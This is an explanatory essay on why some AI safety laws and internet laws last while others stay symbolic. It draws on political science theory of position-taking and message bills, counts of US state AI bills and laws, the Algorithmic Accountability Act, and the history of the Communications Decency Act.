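# Symbolic and durable AI legislation: why some safety laws survive and others do not

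## What symbolic and durable mean when said of a law

A symbolic law mainly expresses a position or reassures the public, and does little to change the conduct it addresses. A durable law still has its core duties in force years after enactment, and officials still apply them, even if legislators have amended the details. Both terms are older than any AI statute, but they matter for AI now because legislatures have passed AI laws quickly, and some of those laws have already disappeared or have had little effect.

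Whether a law is symbolic depends on what people do because of it, and whether it is durable depends on how long it stays in force. People often assume that serious laws last and empty ones fade, but a law can be symbolic, durable, both or neither.

| | Short-lived | Durable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Changes conduct** | Spain's early support for renewable power, which the government later cut back | Bans on smoking in enclosed public places, which most people obey |
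| **Changes little (symbolic)** | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the legislature replaced before it ever took effect | New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which remains in force with weak enforcement |

The placements are rough. The legal theorist Fernández Blanco (2025) argues in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error* that all laws carry some symbolic meaning, so the useful question is how much of a law's effect is symbolic. The New York City entry is also borderline. State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), but the duty still binds employers and a city agency is still assigned to enforce it.

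### Five ways a law can fail

A safety bill can fail in five ways. It may never pass, a court may block it, the legislature may rewrite or repeal it, a higher level of government may override it, or it may stay on the books without being enforced. Most bills never pass. The words "symbolic" and "durable" are needed only for the other four failures, which happen after a bill becomes law.

A court blocks a law with an injunction, an order that forbids the government to enforce it. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case is under way, and to get one the challengers must show, among other things, that they will probably win. A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case. Neither kind removes the law from the statute book, so a blocked law can still take effect. Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, describe a Texas law that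 requires app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to start. In late May 2026 an appeals court let the state enforce it during the appeal, and in July the Supreme Court declined to step in. None of these orders settled whether the law is constitutional. Rulings on part of a law can be just as provisional. A panel of the same appeals court partly upheld a block on another Texas law, which requires companies to filter content for underage users, and the full court then agreed to rehear the case (Law360, *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*).

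The kind of challenge determines how much of a law a lawsuit can remove. An as-applied challenge is an argument that the law is invalid for what one party did or wants to do, while a facial challenge is an argument that it is invalid in general. Facial challenges can remove more of a law but are harder to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the challenger must usually show that the law would be valid in no circumstances, or that it lacks any "plainly legitimate sweep". In free-speech cases, the challenger need only show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones.

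Even the easier test for a facial challenge is hard to meet. The trade group NetChoice brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limit how online platforms moderate posts. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, noting that the decision to litigate them as facial challenges "comes at a cost". The parties had argued almost entirely about feeds like Facebook's, but the laws might also reach direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. A law with many plainly valid applications is therefore difficult to strike down all at once, even if some of its applications are invalid.

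When a law restricts speech, the outcome of a court challenge often depends on how demanding a test the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that target speech because of its content, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review is less demanding than both, and a law passes it if anyone can reasonably conceive of facts that would justify the law.

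Courts applied all three tests to one Texas statute, whose wording stayed the same throughout. It requires websites with a large share of sexual material to verify that visitors are adults. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the history in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, with three justices dissenting. The filtering argument no longer helped the challengers because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means. The majority also observed that strict scrutiny works only if laws almost always fail it in practice, so the choice of test comes close to deciding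 the case.

Legislatures also undo laws, sometimes before the laws take effect. A law's duties begin to bind on its effective date, often a year or more after signature. The gap gives companies and agencies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to lobby for changes before anyone has had to comply. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), before the act had bound anyone. Laws can also expire under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Congress put a ten-year limit into its 1994 ban on assault weapons, and the ban lapsed in 2004.

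Preemption occurs when federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme, displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that bars states from regulating some matter. Courts can also find preemption by implication, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once. States can override their cities' laws in much the same way. A state that loses on free-speech grounds can sometimes pass a narrower law, but better drafting may not help at all against an express federal ban on state rules.

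A law can stay on the books for a long time without being enforced. Thirteen US states still banned consensual sex between men in 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down such bans in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Prosecutors had almost never brought cases under them. Despite their age, these laws were not durable by the definition above, because officials had stopped applying them.

### Measuring whether conduct changes

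Fernández Blanco separates three things that an investigator could measure: compliance, meaning that people who know of the rule do what it prescribes; application, meaning that agencies and courts impose the penalties; and results, meaning that the law achieves what its makers wanted. These usually occur together but need not.

The evidence on the effects of smoking bans is unusually good. In Uruguay, heart attacks fell by 17.1 percent within four years of the ban. Pooled studies from many countries put the drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary syndrome at 16 to 17 percent in the first year. The falls in Spain were much smaller, at 4.2 percent after its first law in 2006 and another 3.1 percent after a second law in 2011. Some of these declines would presumably have happened anyway, as treatment improved and smoking became less popular, so the direction is more reliable than the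 exact percentages. There will rarely be evidence this good for AI safety laws, because the harms they are meant to prevent are mostly rare or have not happened yet, and a year without a disaster is weak evidence that a law prevented one.

Compliance figures also mislead because people may do what a law requires for their own reasons. Fernández Blanco imagines Maria, a restaurant owner who knows about the smoking ban. On most days she doesn't smoke at work for the sake of her staff and customers, but on a few bad days only the ban stops her. A survey that counted all smoke-free restaurants would overstate the law's effect, while one that counted only people who obey because of the law would understate it. The same problem arises when an AI developer publishes a safety plan it had written before any statute required one.

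Enforcement actions are easy to count, but the counts are harder to interpret than other evidence. An agency may bring no cases because everyone obeys the law or because nobody checks. Some legal scholars, for example, class laws against genocide as mainly symbolic because states hardly ever apply them. But Fernández Blanco counts them among the laws that work, since they rest on broad social agreement, which would explain why people obey them. A large penalty may likewise deter a cautious company for years without a single prosecution. To tell deterrence from neglect, an investigator has to look at how the people and companies covered by the law behave.

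Under Fernández Blanco's test, a law that people widely ignore is symbolic only if some part of the public values what it stands for more than what it literally requires. Pedestrians in many cities ignore the rules against jaywalking, but those rules are not symbolic, because nobody regards them as a statement of values. The bans on sex between men met the condition, since many groups fought to keep them even though they did not stop the conduct.

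### Measuring whether a law lasts

Researchers disagree about what makes a law durable. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on climate policy, collects their definitions. Some scholars require a law to last without significant change. Others require only that it resist erosion or repeal, and a few expect a durable policy to grow stricter over time. The book itself starts from the definition that a durable policy "endures and is influential". Researchers have not agreed on a minimum age, though they often use one electoral cycle.

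Whether a law counts as durable depends as much on when the count starts as on the threshold. New York City passed its hiring law in 2021 and began to enforce it on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's consumer and worker agency, DCWP. In December 2026 the law is nearly five years old counted from enactment, and under three and a half counted from enforcement. Colorado's AI Act was on the statute book for two years, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". Counting from enactment therefore overstates how long AI laws have operated in practice.

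Counting amendments is also a poor way to judge durability. It would group Spain's smoking ban, which a second law built on, with Colorado's AI Act, whose replacement is narrower. It is more useful to check whether the core duty grew, shrank or vanished. A law can also weaken while its text stays the same. *The Quest for Durability* describes policies that "drift", such as a welfare payment that loses value because nobody adjusts it for inflation. A statute that uses a fixed amount of computing power to identify the most powerful AI models runs a similar risk, since models below the threshold keep getting better.

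A durable policy can be a bad one. The same chapter points to long-lived transport and farming policies that lock in pollution and that environmentalists would like to end. It also warns that researchers tend to start with policies that lasted and trace their origins. Policies that ended early get much less attention, and without studying them nobody can tell which features make a policy last.

### Why effects and not motives

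Many writers would define symbolic law by what the legislators intended. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control*, a chapter on how courts review such laws, includes deception in the definition, so that a symbolic law has an official purpose it cannot achieve and a hidden purpose it can. Sometimes the evidence of such intent looks good. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* (2006) describes a British bill against religious hatred as a signal to the Muslim minority that the government took its concerns seriously, and says the bill was drafted on the assumption that prosecutors would rarely use it.

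Legislators' motives are hidden and usually mixed. Vague drafting might be a clue, but as Fernández Blanco points out, it is hard to tell bad drafting from a wish to see the law disobeyed. She adds that sincere laws can become symbolic later. Her main example is abortion bans, which she takes to be an honest attempt to protect the fetus. She cites figures showing that 39 percent of unintended pregnancies end in abortion in countries with complete bans, against 41 percent in countries that allow it. The comparison is crude, because those countries differ in income and much else, but her point that a law can become symbolic without anyone planning it does not depend on the comparison.

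The opposite case, in which a court stops a law after companies have already acted on it, is harder. The duties in Texas's app-store law were due to begin on January 1, 2026, and a judge blocked the law only days before. Companies cannot build age checks and consent screens in a few days, so those that meant to comply had to start work while the lawsuits were still pending. Apple was among them. After the ruling, it paused its plans for Texas but kept its new tool for sharing a user's age range with app developers available worldwide.

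If the courts had then struck the law down for good but the tool had stayed, anyone who looked only at the statute book would call the law a failure, and a cynic might add that its sponsors had only ever wanted publicity. Both could be right, and the law would still have helped change how a company as large as Apple handles age. How much it helped would be open to dispute, since Apple also had similar laws in Utah and Louisiana to satisfy. The dates of Apple's engineering work and what it did in places with no such law could narrow that dispute. No comparable evidence would show the Texas legislators' motives, and the age checks would be the same whatever those motives were.

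Under a definition based on effects, calling a law symbolic on the day a governor signs it is only a prediction. Nobody can confirm it until the law's duties take effect and someone checks what companies do differently.

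## Why legislators back laws that may change little

Passing a law takes votes, staff time and favours, yet legislators back laws that may change little. Sociologists, political scientists and lawyers offered explanations for this long before anyone tried to regulate AI. Most of the theory comes from four works published between 1963 and 1990. All four imply that a legislator can gain from a law whatever happens after the vote, but they differ over who else gains and who loses.

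### Reassurance, status and position-taking

Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) starts from a difference in attention. Most people belong to no group that follows a given regulator. They know a policy by its name, the speeches about it and the news that it passed. Organised groups such as utilities and trade associations have money at stake, so they follow the rates, licences and exemptions. When an unorganised public feels threatened, it wants a sign that somebody has taken the threat in hand, and a strongly worded statute gives it one. The public then stops paying attention, and the organised groups bargain with the agency over how to apply the law. Edelman's examples included antitrust law, the regulation of utilities and the progressive income tax, whose steep official rates coexisted with exemptions that few voters knew about. (Lauren Edelman, who wrote about symbolic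 compliance inside companies, is a different scholar.)

The weak point in this argument is its evidence, because Edelman treats a quiet public as a reassured one, and people also go quiet when a law works or when they never cared much. To tell these cases apart, we need to look at what the organised groups received. In Texas, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act got much attention when a legislator introduced it in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state bills for its clients. By the time it passed, legislators had cut many of the duties on private companies and applied them only to public bodies. The law still forbids some uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, but its title did not change, so a Texan who knew only the title would overestimate what the law does.

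The sociologist Joseph Gusfield gave the public a more active part than Edelman did. In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), his study of the American temperance movement, he argued that groups compete for respect as well as income. When a government turns one group's morals into law, it ranks that group above its rivals, so the group gains status from enactment even if the police never enforce the law. In Gusfield's reading, national Prohibition wrote the standards of rural, native-born Protestants into the Constitution against the habits of urban Catholic immigrants, and those standards remained official however much people drank. Unlike Edelman's account, his explains why supporters keep defending a law after it is widely known to have failed.

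Some of the fight over AI laws is also about status. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, recounts that White House officials have called Colorado's AI Act and New York's frontier safety law "woke". The word signals to voters whose side the law is on, and has little to do with whether the developer of a very large model should have to publish a safety plan.

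David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that members of Congress want only to be re-elected. They can advertise their names, claim credit for benefits, or take positions. Claiming credit works only if voters believe that the member personally brought the benefit about, which is plausible for a bridge in the district but not for a national law that needed hundreds of other votes. Taking a position does not depend on that belief. The member controls it alone, voters can check it, and it cannot fail. Voters therefore reward the statement, and the member has little reason to follow what happens after the vote unless an organised group is watching.

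On this account, voters mostly don't hold one representative out of 435 responsible for how an agency enforced a statute, and it would be unfair if they did. But they reward a member equally for backing a law that works, a law that never takes effect, or a bill that dies in committee.

Law professor John Dwyer's main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) is a section of the Clean Air Act of 1970 that required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety" for public health. Scientists know of no safe dose for many carcinogens, so a literal reading required zero emissions, which for some industries meant closing plants. Members of Congress could vote for clean air without having to vote for closures. The EPA rarely used the section and regulated only seven pollutants under it in twenty years.

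The command was still law, and environmental groups sued the agency for falling short of it. In 1987 a federal appeals court gave the command a meaning the agency could apply, holding that "safe" did not mean free of risk and that the EPA could consider cost when it set the extra margin. Congress replaced the scheme in 1990 with a list of 189 pollutants and standards based on what the cleanest plants achieved. Dwyer objects that this kind of statute moves the hard choice from legislators, who answer to voters, to regulators and judges, who mostly do not. Such a statute is also hard to amend, because any amendment looks like a vote for pollution. An AI statute that ordered developers to rule out a harm nobody can measure would put its regulator in the EPA's position.

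### What a doomed bill tells voters

Mayhew's argument leaves a puzzle about message bills, which have little prospect of passing. If everybody knows a bill will fail, introducing it seems to prove nothing about the sponsor, so voters should ignore it.

Gibbs and Cameron (2020), in *Virtue Signaling*, work through the puzzle with a formal model. A legislator is either a "zealot", who shares the voter's wish to get rid of some existing law, or a "slacker", who cares only about holding office. The voter cannot tell which. Opponents will block any bill for now, and everyone knows it. Each bill costs its sponsor time and effort, *k*. Office is worth *b*, and the voter notices what the legislator does with probability ζ (zeta). A slacker who copied a zealot's *n* bills would pay *nk* and gain ζ*b* on average, since the bills help him only if the voter notices them. The bills therefore separate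 the two types once

*n* ≥ ζ*b* / *k*.

Suppose office is worth 10 units, each bill takes effort worth 1 unit, and the voter notices 30 percent of the time. A slacker would gain 3 units on average from introducing two bills and spend only 2, so he would introduce them too, and the voter would learn nothing. At three bills he no longer gains. The zealot still goes ahead, because re-election also gives him a chance to change the law later if the opposition weakens. Under this model, the voter learns little from one hopeless bill but can learn a good deal from a long series. President Obama vetoed a repeal of his health care law in January 2016, and by the time the House failed to override the veto, Republican repeal bills had failed 63 times.

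Public attention to a subject such as AI raises ζ, so legislators must do more to stand out when the subject becomes popular. Easier drafting lowers *k*, which has the same effect. If staff can adapt somebody else's text in half the time, the zealot needs six bills to send the signal that three used to send. Under this model, the number of AI bills would grow even if no legislator had become more serious.

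The model also breaks the usual link between message bills and insincerity. The legislator who sends the message is the one who means it.

In *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021) studied 1,007 bills from the 110th to the 114th Congresses (2007 to the start of 2017). They used cosponsorships, votes and the positions of interest groups to place each bill, the existing policy it would replace and the members of Congress on a single left-right scale. They classed a bill as hopeless if the legislator whose agreement it needed stood at least as close to the existing policy as to the bill, and they found that most of the bills were hopeless.

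They then looked at who sponsored such bills and on which issues. In most cases the chance that a member would sponsor a hopeless bill on a given issue was close to zero. It rose to nearly 20 percent for members of the minority party when the issue affected an unusually large share of jobs in their districts. Members far from the political centre of their chamber were about seven percentage points more likely to sponsor one than those nearest the centre. Bills with a real chance of passing showed neither pattern, which is good evidence that the two kinds of bill serve different purposes. The model also predicts that members will sponsor more hopeless bills when they expect to gain power soon. The researchers found no detectable sign of this, but their measure of that expectation (the odds that the member's party would win its chamber) was crude.

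The method identifies bills that could not pass but not why members introduced them, so a member with a sincere but unpopular idea counts as a messenger. The sample also includes only bills on which interest groups took an early position, so it probably leaves out many of the emptiest bills.

Voters might reward a legislator for sponsoring a bill that is bound to fail, see the sponsor as ineffective, or not care. *Worth a Try?* (2025), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association, tests these possibilities with a survey experiment and data on real legislators. In the experiment, voters who shared the legislator's party and view of the issue strongly rewarded the sponsor of a doomed bill. The effect was larger among the people most likely to hear about such bills outside a survey, and the data on real legislators showed the same pattern. This is evidence that legislators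 gain support from their own side, which counts most in a primary, but it does not show how other voters respond.

Rewarding symbolic votes is less troubling if those votes accurately show legislators' positions. LegBranch's *Honest messengers*, a summary of a 2019 conference paper, suggests that they do. The researchers sorted final-passage votes from the eight Obama years into those that could have produced a law and those that could not. They estimated members' ideological positions from the first group alone and then from all the votes, and found no systematic difference. The result was the same for the four Congresses of the Eisenhower years, when the parties were far less polarised.

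The second set of votes includes the first, so the two estimates look more alike than they would if the sets were separate. The estimates also measure a member's general ideology and may miss a retreat on one subject. Companies lobby hardest when a bill might pass, so a legislator who votes for an AI bill with no chance of passing has not yet faced that pressure. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss a vote on such a bill as pretence.

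### How many AI bills become law

Congress offers little evidence for testing any of this on AI. In *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn cite a Brennan Center tracker that lists over 150 AI bills introduced in the House and Senate in 2023 and 2024. None became law, but Congress enacts only around 2 percent of all bills introduced, so 150 ordinary bills would yield about three laws.

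The states have passed far more AI laws. In November 2025, MultiState counted 1,136 AI bills introduced that year and 136 enacted, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* later updated the count for the full year. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn used data from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) going back to 2019.

| Period | Source | AI bills introduced | Enacted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
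| 2019 to 2024 | Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 888 | 127 | 14% |
| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025, to November 21 | MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| 2025, full year | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

The sources define AI bills differently. MultiState includes bills on facial recognition, self-driving cars and budget lines for AI education, and its 2024 total is a third higher than the 470 that Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn report for that year. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracks a narrower set, and its report *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) gives an enactment rate of about 9 percent.

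According to MultiState, less than 15 percent of all state bills become law, so the 12 percent rate for AI bills is ordinary. A thousand failed AI bills are therefore no more proof of posturing than failed bills on roads and schools are. The 12 percent is also slightly too low. Legislators in New York and some other states often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts the New York pairs twice among introductions but once among laws. New York accounts for roughly a tenth of state AI bills, so a correction would add less than a percentage point.

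Of the 136 laws in the November count, only 26 placed duties on private developers of AI systems or on the businesses that use them, which is 2.3 percent of the bills introduced. The full-year figures, 28 of 1,208, give the same rate. This rate fits Edelman best, but it is somewhat suspect because the 1,208 include hundreds of bills that never aimed to regulate a company. Bills about the private sector would be a better denominator. The NCSL counted 589 of those in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), an article from an association of privacy professionals. MultiState's 28 laws are a little under 5 percent of the NCSL's 589 bills, though the two organisations surely classified bills differently.

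The comparison is cleaner in the six-year data because one source categorized all the bills. Legislatures approved 36 of 169 bills that set up studies or commissions (21 percent), 52 of 296 on government use of AI (18 percent), and 23 of 264 on private-sector use (9 percent). Some bills fall into more than one category, but a bill to study AI was still more than twice as likely to pass as a bill about how companies use it.

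Position-taking would produce this gradient, but so would opposition to the bills. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) attributes the low rate to disagreement among legislators and resistance from industry. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the way individual bills failed helps. Governors vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and Virginia's broad bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2025, after both had passed the legislature. Bills that win majorities in both chambers were never hopeless in the sense that Gibbs and colleagues use, but a count of failures does not distinguish them from bills that were ignored.

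The laws that did pass also do more than one would expect from the 2.3 percent figure. Nearly half of the 2025 laws, 67 of 144, restrict deepfakes, mostly by making it a crime or grounds for a lawsuit to create or share them. Those laws put few duties on AI companies, but people who break them face real penalties. Only 27 of the 144 contained no mandate. Hayden found 276 state laws over three years that touch on AI, of which 33, passed in 12 states, regulate developers or the businesses that use AI.

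Opponents of state regulation quote the larger numbers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 when he argued that the states were going in fifty directions. Most of those bills will die, as most bills do. A message bill can therefore become evidence for its sponsor's opponents, an effect not anticipated in any of the four classic works.

States appear to have introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 but enacted fewer laws. MultiState had counted 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March, well above the total for all of 2025, according to a copy of its tracker page on Longterm Wiki (2026). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which keeps its own count, found 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1. At the same point in 2025, it had found 121 laws in 39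 states. California and several other states had not finished legislating by July, so the final enactment rate for 2026 will be higher than these figures imply. On December 1, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reported that nearly every state in session that year had introduced AI legislation.

Part of the rise in bill numbers comes from reintroduced bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that 23 states let unfinished bills carry over from 2025 into 2026. In another 21, sponsors had to reintroduce bills that failed in 2025. The same proposal from the same legislator can therefore be counted once or twice, depending on the chamber's rules.

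Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most of these laws require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. Edelman's theory does not explain these laws well, because parents are a very diffuse public and still got laws that impose duties on companies. The theory would fit better if the industry had already wanted those duties.

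### Copied text

If legislators introduce bills mainly to be seen doing so, they have little reason to write their own. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, looked for copying in 1,804 AI bills (1,564 state and 240 federal) introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Around 30 percent of the bills focused on setting up task forces.

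The researchers compared the bills with three templates that outside groups had published or circulated. One reportedly came from Workday, a large maker of human resources software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights organisation, wrote another, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws for state legislators, wrote the third. A program split each text into sentences, ignored those shorter than ten words, and scored how closely each remaining sentence in a bill matched each one in a template. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80 percent or better.

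Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee text, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. Together that is about 1.4 percent of the sample, so these templates account for very few of the bills. The figure is a minimum for copying overall, since the program did not check whether legislators copied from each other, which is probably more common. The direction of copying is also not always clear. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee text date from 2023, and the committee released its text only in December of that year. Probably either the committee took some language from the bills or both drew on an older text.

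Copied text is weak evidence that a bill is only symbolic. The closest match in the study is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024, a Senate bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. The committee and the ACLU both endorsed the bill, wanted its contents to become law, and so had good reason to supply careful wording. Workday's template also had a practical purpose, since a company whose products a law would cover wants a law it can accept, as Edelman would expect of an organised group. Matches with Workday's text peaked in 2024 and fell to one in early 2025, perhaps because press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups had made it awkward to sponsor.

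### One bill in four Congresses

The Algorithmic Accountability Act shows how hard it is to classify a single bill. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to require large companies to assess their high-risk automated systems for bias and threats to privacy. It died in committee. New versions followed in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the first two also died in committee.

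This appears to be a message bill. Democrats sponsored it, and Republicans held at least one chamber of Congress when the sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2023 and 2025. In 2022 Democrats held both chambers and the White House, but the bill still did not advance, since it would have needed Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster. This fits Mayhew's argument that legislators benefit from taking positions even when their bills do not pass.

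But the sponsors did more work than merely taking a position required. They rewrote the bill for 2022. The new version listed the kinds of decision it covered, such as those on jobs, housing and credit. It would have required companies to send summaries of their assessments to the FTC, and given the agency 75 more staff and a new technology bureau. Clarke also sat on the House committee that would have to approve the bill. In July 2022 that committee voted 53 to 2 for a broader, bipartisan privacy bill that would have made companies holding large amounts of personal data assess their algorithms, but the full House never voted on it.

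The idea also spread among the states. Pham and colleagues put 319 bills in a consumer protection group that includes requirements for impact assessments and audits. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required businesses to carry out such assessments, though legislators later replaced the act. It is unclear how much of this came from the federal bill, because academics and European lawmakers were promoting the same idea in the same years. Still, it suggests that a bill can achieve something even if it keeps failing to pass. Reintroducing a bill keeps the draft current and gives allies a text to improve while they wait for a majority.

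Gibbs and Cameron point out that time spent on a doomed bill leaves a legislator less time to prepare one that could pass. This loss should be greatest where legislatures have the least time. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only once every two years, so a bill introduced for show there competes for time with everything else the state needs to pass.

### Laws that work by declaring a standard

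Supporters of expressive legislation make a stronger objection, that a statute can change behaviour just by stating what a society expects. Some evidence for this comes from Patricia Funk's (2007) study of Swiss cantons that had required citizens to vote and charged non-voters a token fine. Turnout fell when cantons abolished the duty, although the fine had been too small to be much of a deterrent.

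A law with that effect isn't symbolic, however small its penalty, because it changes how people behave. The objection is therefore a reason not to judge a law by its fines, but it doesn't justify laws that change nothing. The objection may not apply as well to AI. Neighbours in a small Swiss town notice who doesn't vote, but outsiders don't see a developer's safety tests, so a norm has less influence on developers unless the law also makes some of the testing public.

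### Telling a gesture from an attempt

The model of zealots and slackers suggests that a legislator who only wants credit will do what voters can see, such as introducing a bill and speaking for it, and has no reason to do work they cannot see. Revising a bill after a defeat is therefore better evidence of a serious attempt than reintroducing it unchanged. After the veto of SB 1047, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a different AI safety bill, SB 53, in 2025, and the governor signed it. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. By contrast, Representative Rob Woodall of Georgia introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax in each of five consecutive Congresses between 2011 and 2020. He never sat on the committee that writes tax law, and he faced no serious primary challenger between his first election and the announcement of his retirement.

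Enforcement provisions are weaker evidence of commitment than they appear. A named agency, a penalty and a starting date suggest that the drafter imagined someone applying the law, and their absence from a bill that claims to regulate is a bad sign. But legislators never have to spend the money promised in a bill that fails. The 75 new staff in the Algorithmic Accountability Act would be evidence of commitment only if Congress budgeted for them. Opponents' behaviour is harder to fake. Companies rarely pay lobbyists to fight a bill that they expect to die or that would not affect them, so heavy lobbying, or an industry's effort to supply its own text, suggests that companies think the bill could bind them.

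Sometimes the best clue to whether sponsors are serious is which bill they attach a proposal to. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill that their party was determined to pass. That was a serious attempt by any of these tests, even though the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cato Institute.

Bills against regulation can be symbolic too. ALEC's model act offers companies temporary relief from state rules while they try out new AI products. Adopting it changes something only if companies apply for the relief and the rules would otherwise have held them back. The title of Montana's 2025 "Right to Compute" law suggests freedom from government, but the law includes a new requirement that anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure write a risk management policy.

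## The Communications Decency Act, COPA and the internet laws that lasted

The first internet laws are a good test of these ideas because most of the lawsuits over them ended years ago. Between 1996 and 2003 Congress passed half a dozen laws to protect children online. They took different legal forms, including criminal bans, a rule about data and a condition on federal grants. Courts blocked or struck down the main parts of three of them, and most of the rest are still in force.

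### The Exon amendment

In 1995 Congress was rewriting the country's telecommunications law. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed adding a ban on sending indecent material to children over computer networks. He kept a blue binder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet and invited colleagues to look through it. The Senate adopted his amendment 84 to 16.

Exon followed a legal model that had already survived in court. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent recorded phone messages. Congress then passed a version that let phone services avoid liability by checking callers' ages, and appeals courts upheld it. Exon extended the same section of federal law to computers and gave online speakers similar defences.

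Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat who later sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the Senate, offered an alternative meant to encourage companies and parents to filter content themselves. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept both approaches. To describe the forbidden material, the House negotiators chose "indecent" by a single vote over "harmful to minors", a narrower phrase with a better record in court.

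President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act (CDA) on February 8, 1996, as part of a larger telecommunications law. Senator Patrick Leahy voted against the law because he thought it was too broad, according to MTSU's encyclopedia article *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

The CDA made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18. It also made it a crime to knowingly send or display to a minor anything "patently offensive" about sexual or excretory activities or organs. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the ACLU, which sued on the day Clinton signed the law. The law's legal trouble came from its restrictions on indecent speech, which the First Amendment protects between adults, unlike the narrow category of obscenity.

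### Why the indecency provisions fell

A panel of three federal judges blocked the provisions in June 1996, and the government appealed directly to the Supreme Court. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices. The government had argued that the internet resembled radio, where the Court had let regulators restrict indecent programmes. Stevens replied that radio had a long history of regulation and few available frequencies, and that it reached listeners uninvited. None of this was true of the internet, so he gave online speech full protection.

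Most of the act's problems came from its wording. Congress did not define "indecent" and made no exception for material with educational or artistic value. The act covered charities and private individuals as well as businesses, and parents could not consent on their children's behalf. Stevens pointed out that a parent who e-mailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it indecent. Anyone who disliked a discussion in a chat room could also shut it down by announcing that a minor was present, since the other participants would then know that a child was receiving their messages.

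The act's defences did not help enough, because most non-commercial speakers could not afford the credit card checks available to commercial pornography sites, and nobody could check ages in e-mail, newsgroups or chat rooms. The government also had to prove that less restrictive methods would not work as well, and it had not. The Supreme Court added that Congress had made no detailed findings about the act's special problems and had not even held hearings on them.

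Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with most of this but thought the flaw might be temporary. She saw the act as an attempt to create adult zones online, like zoning rules that keep sex shops away from schools. In her view, it failed because websites could not yet tell adults from children, and she expected the technology to improve.

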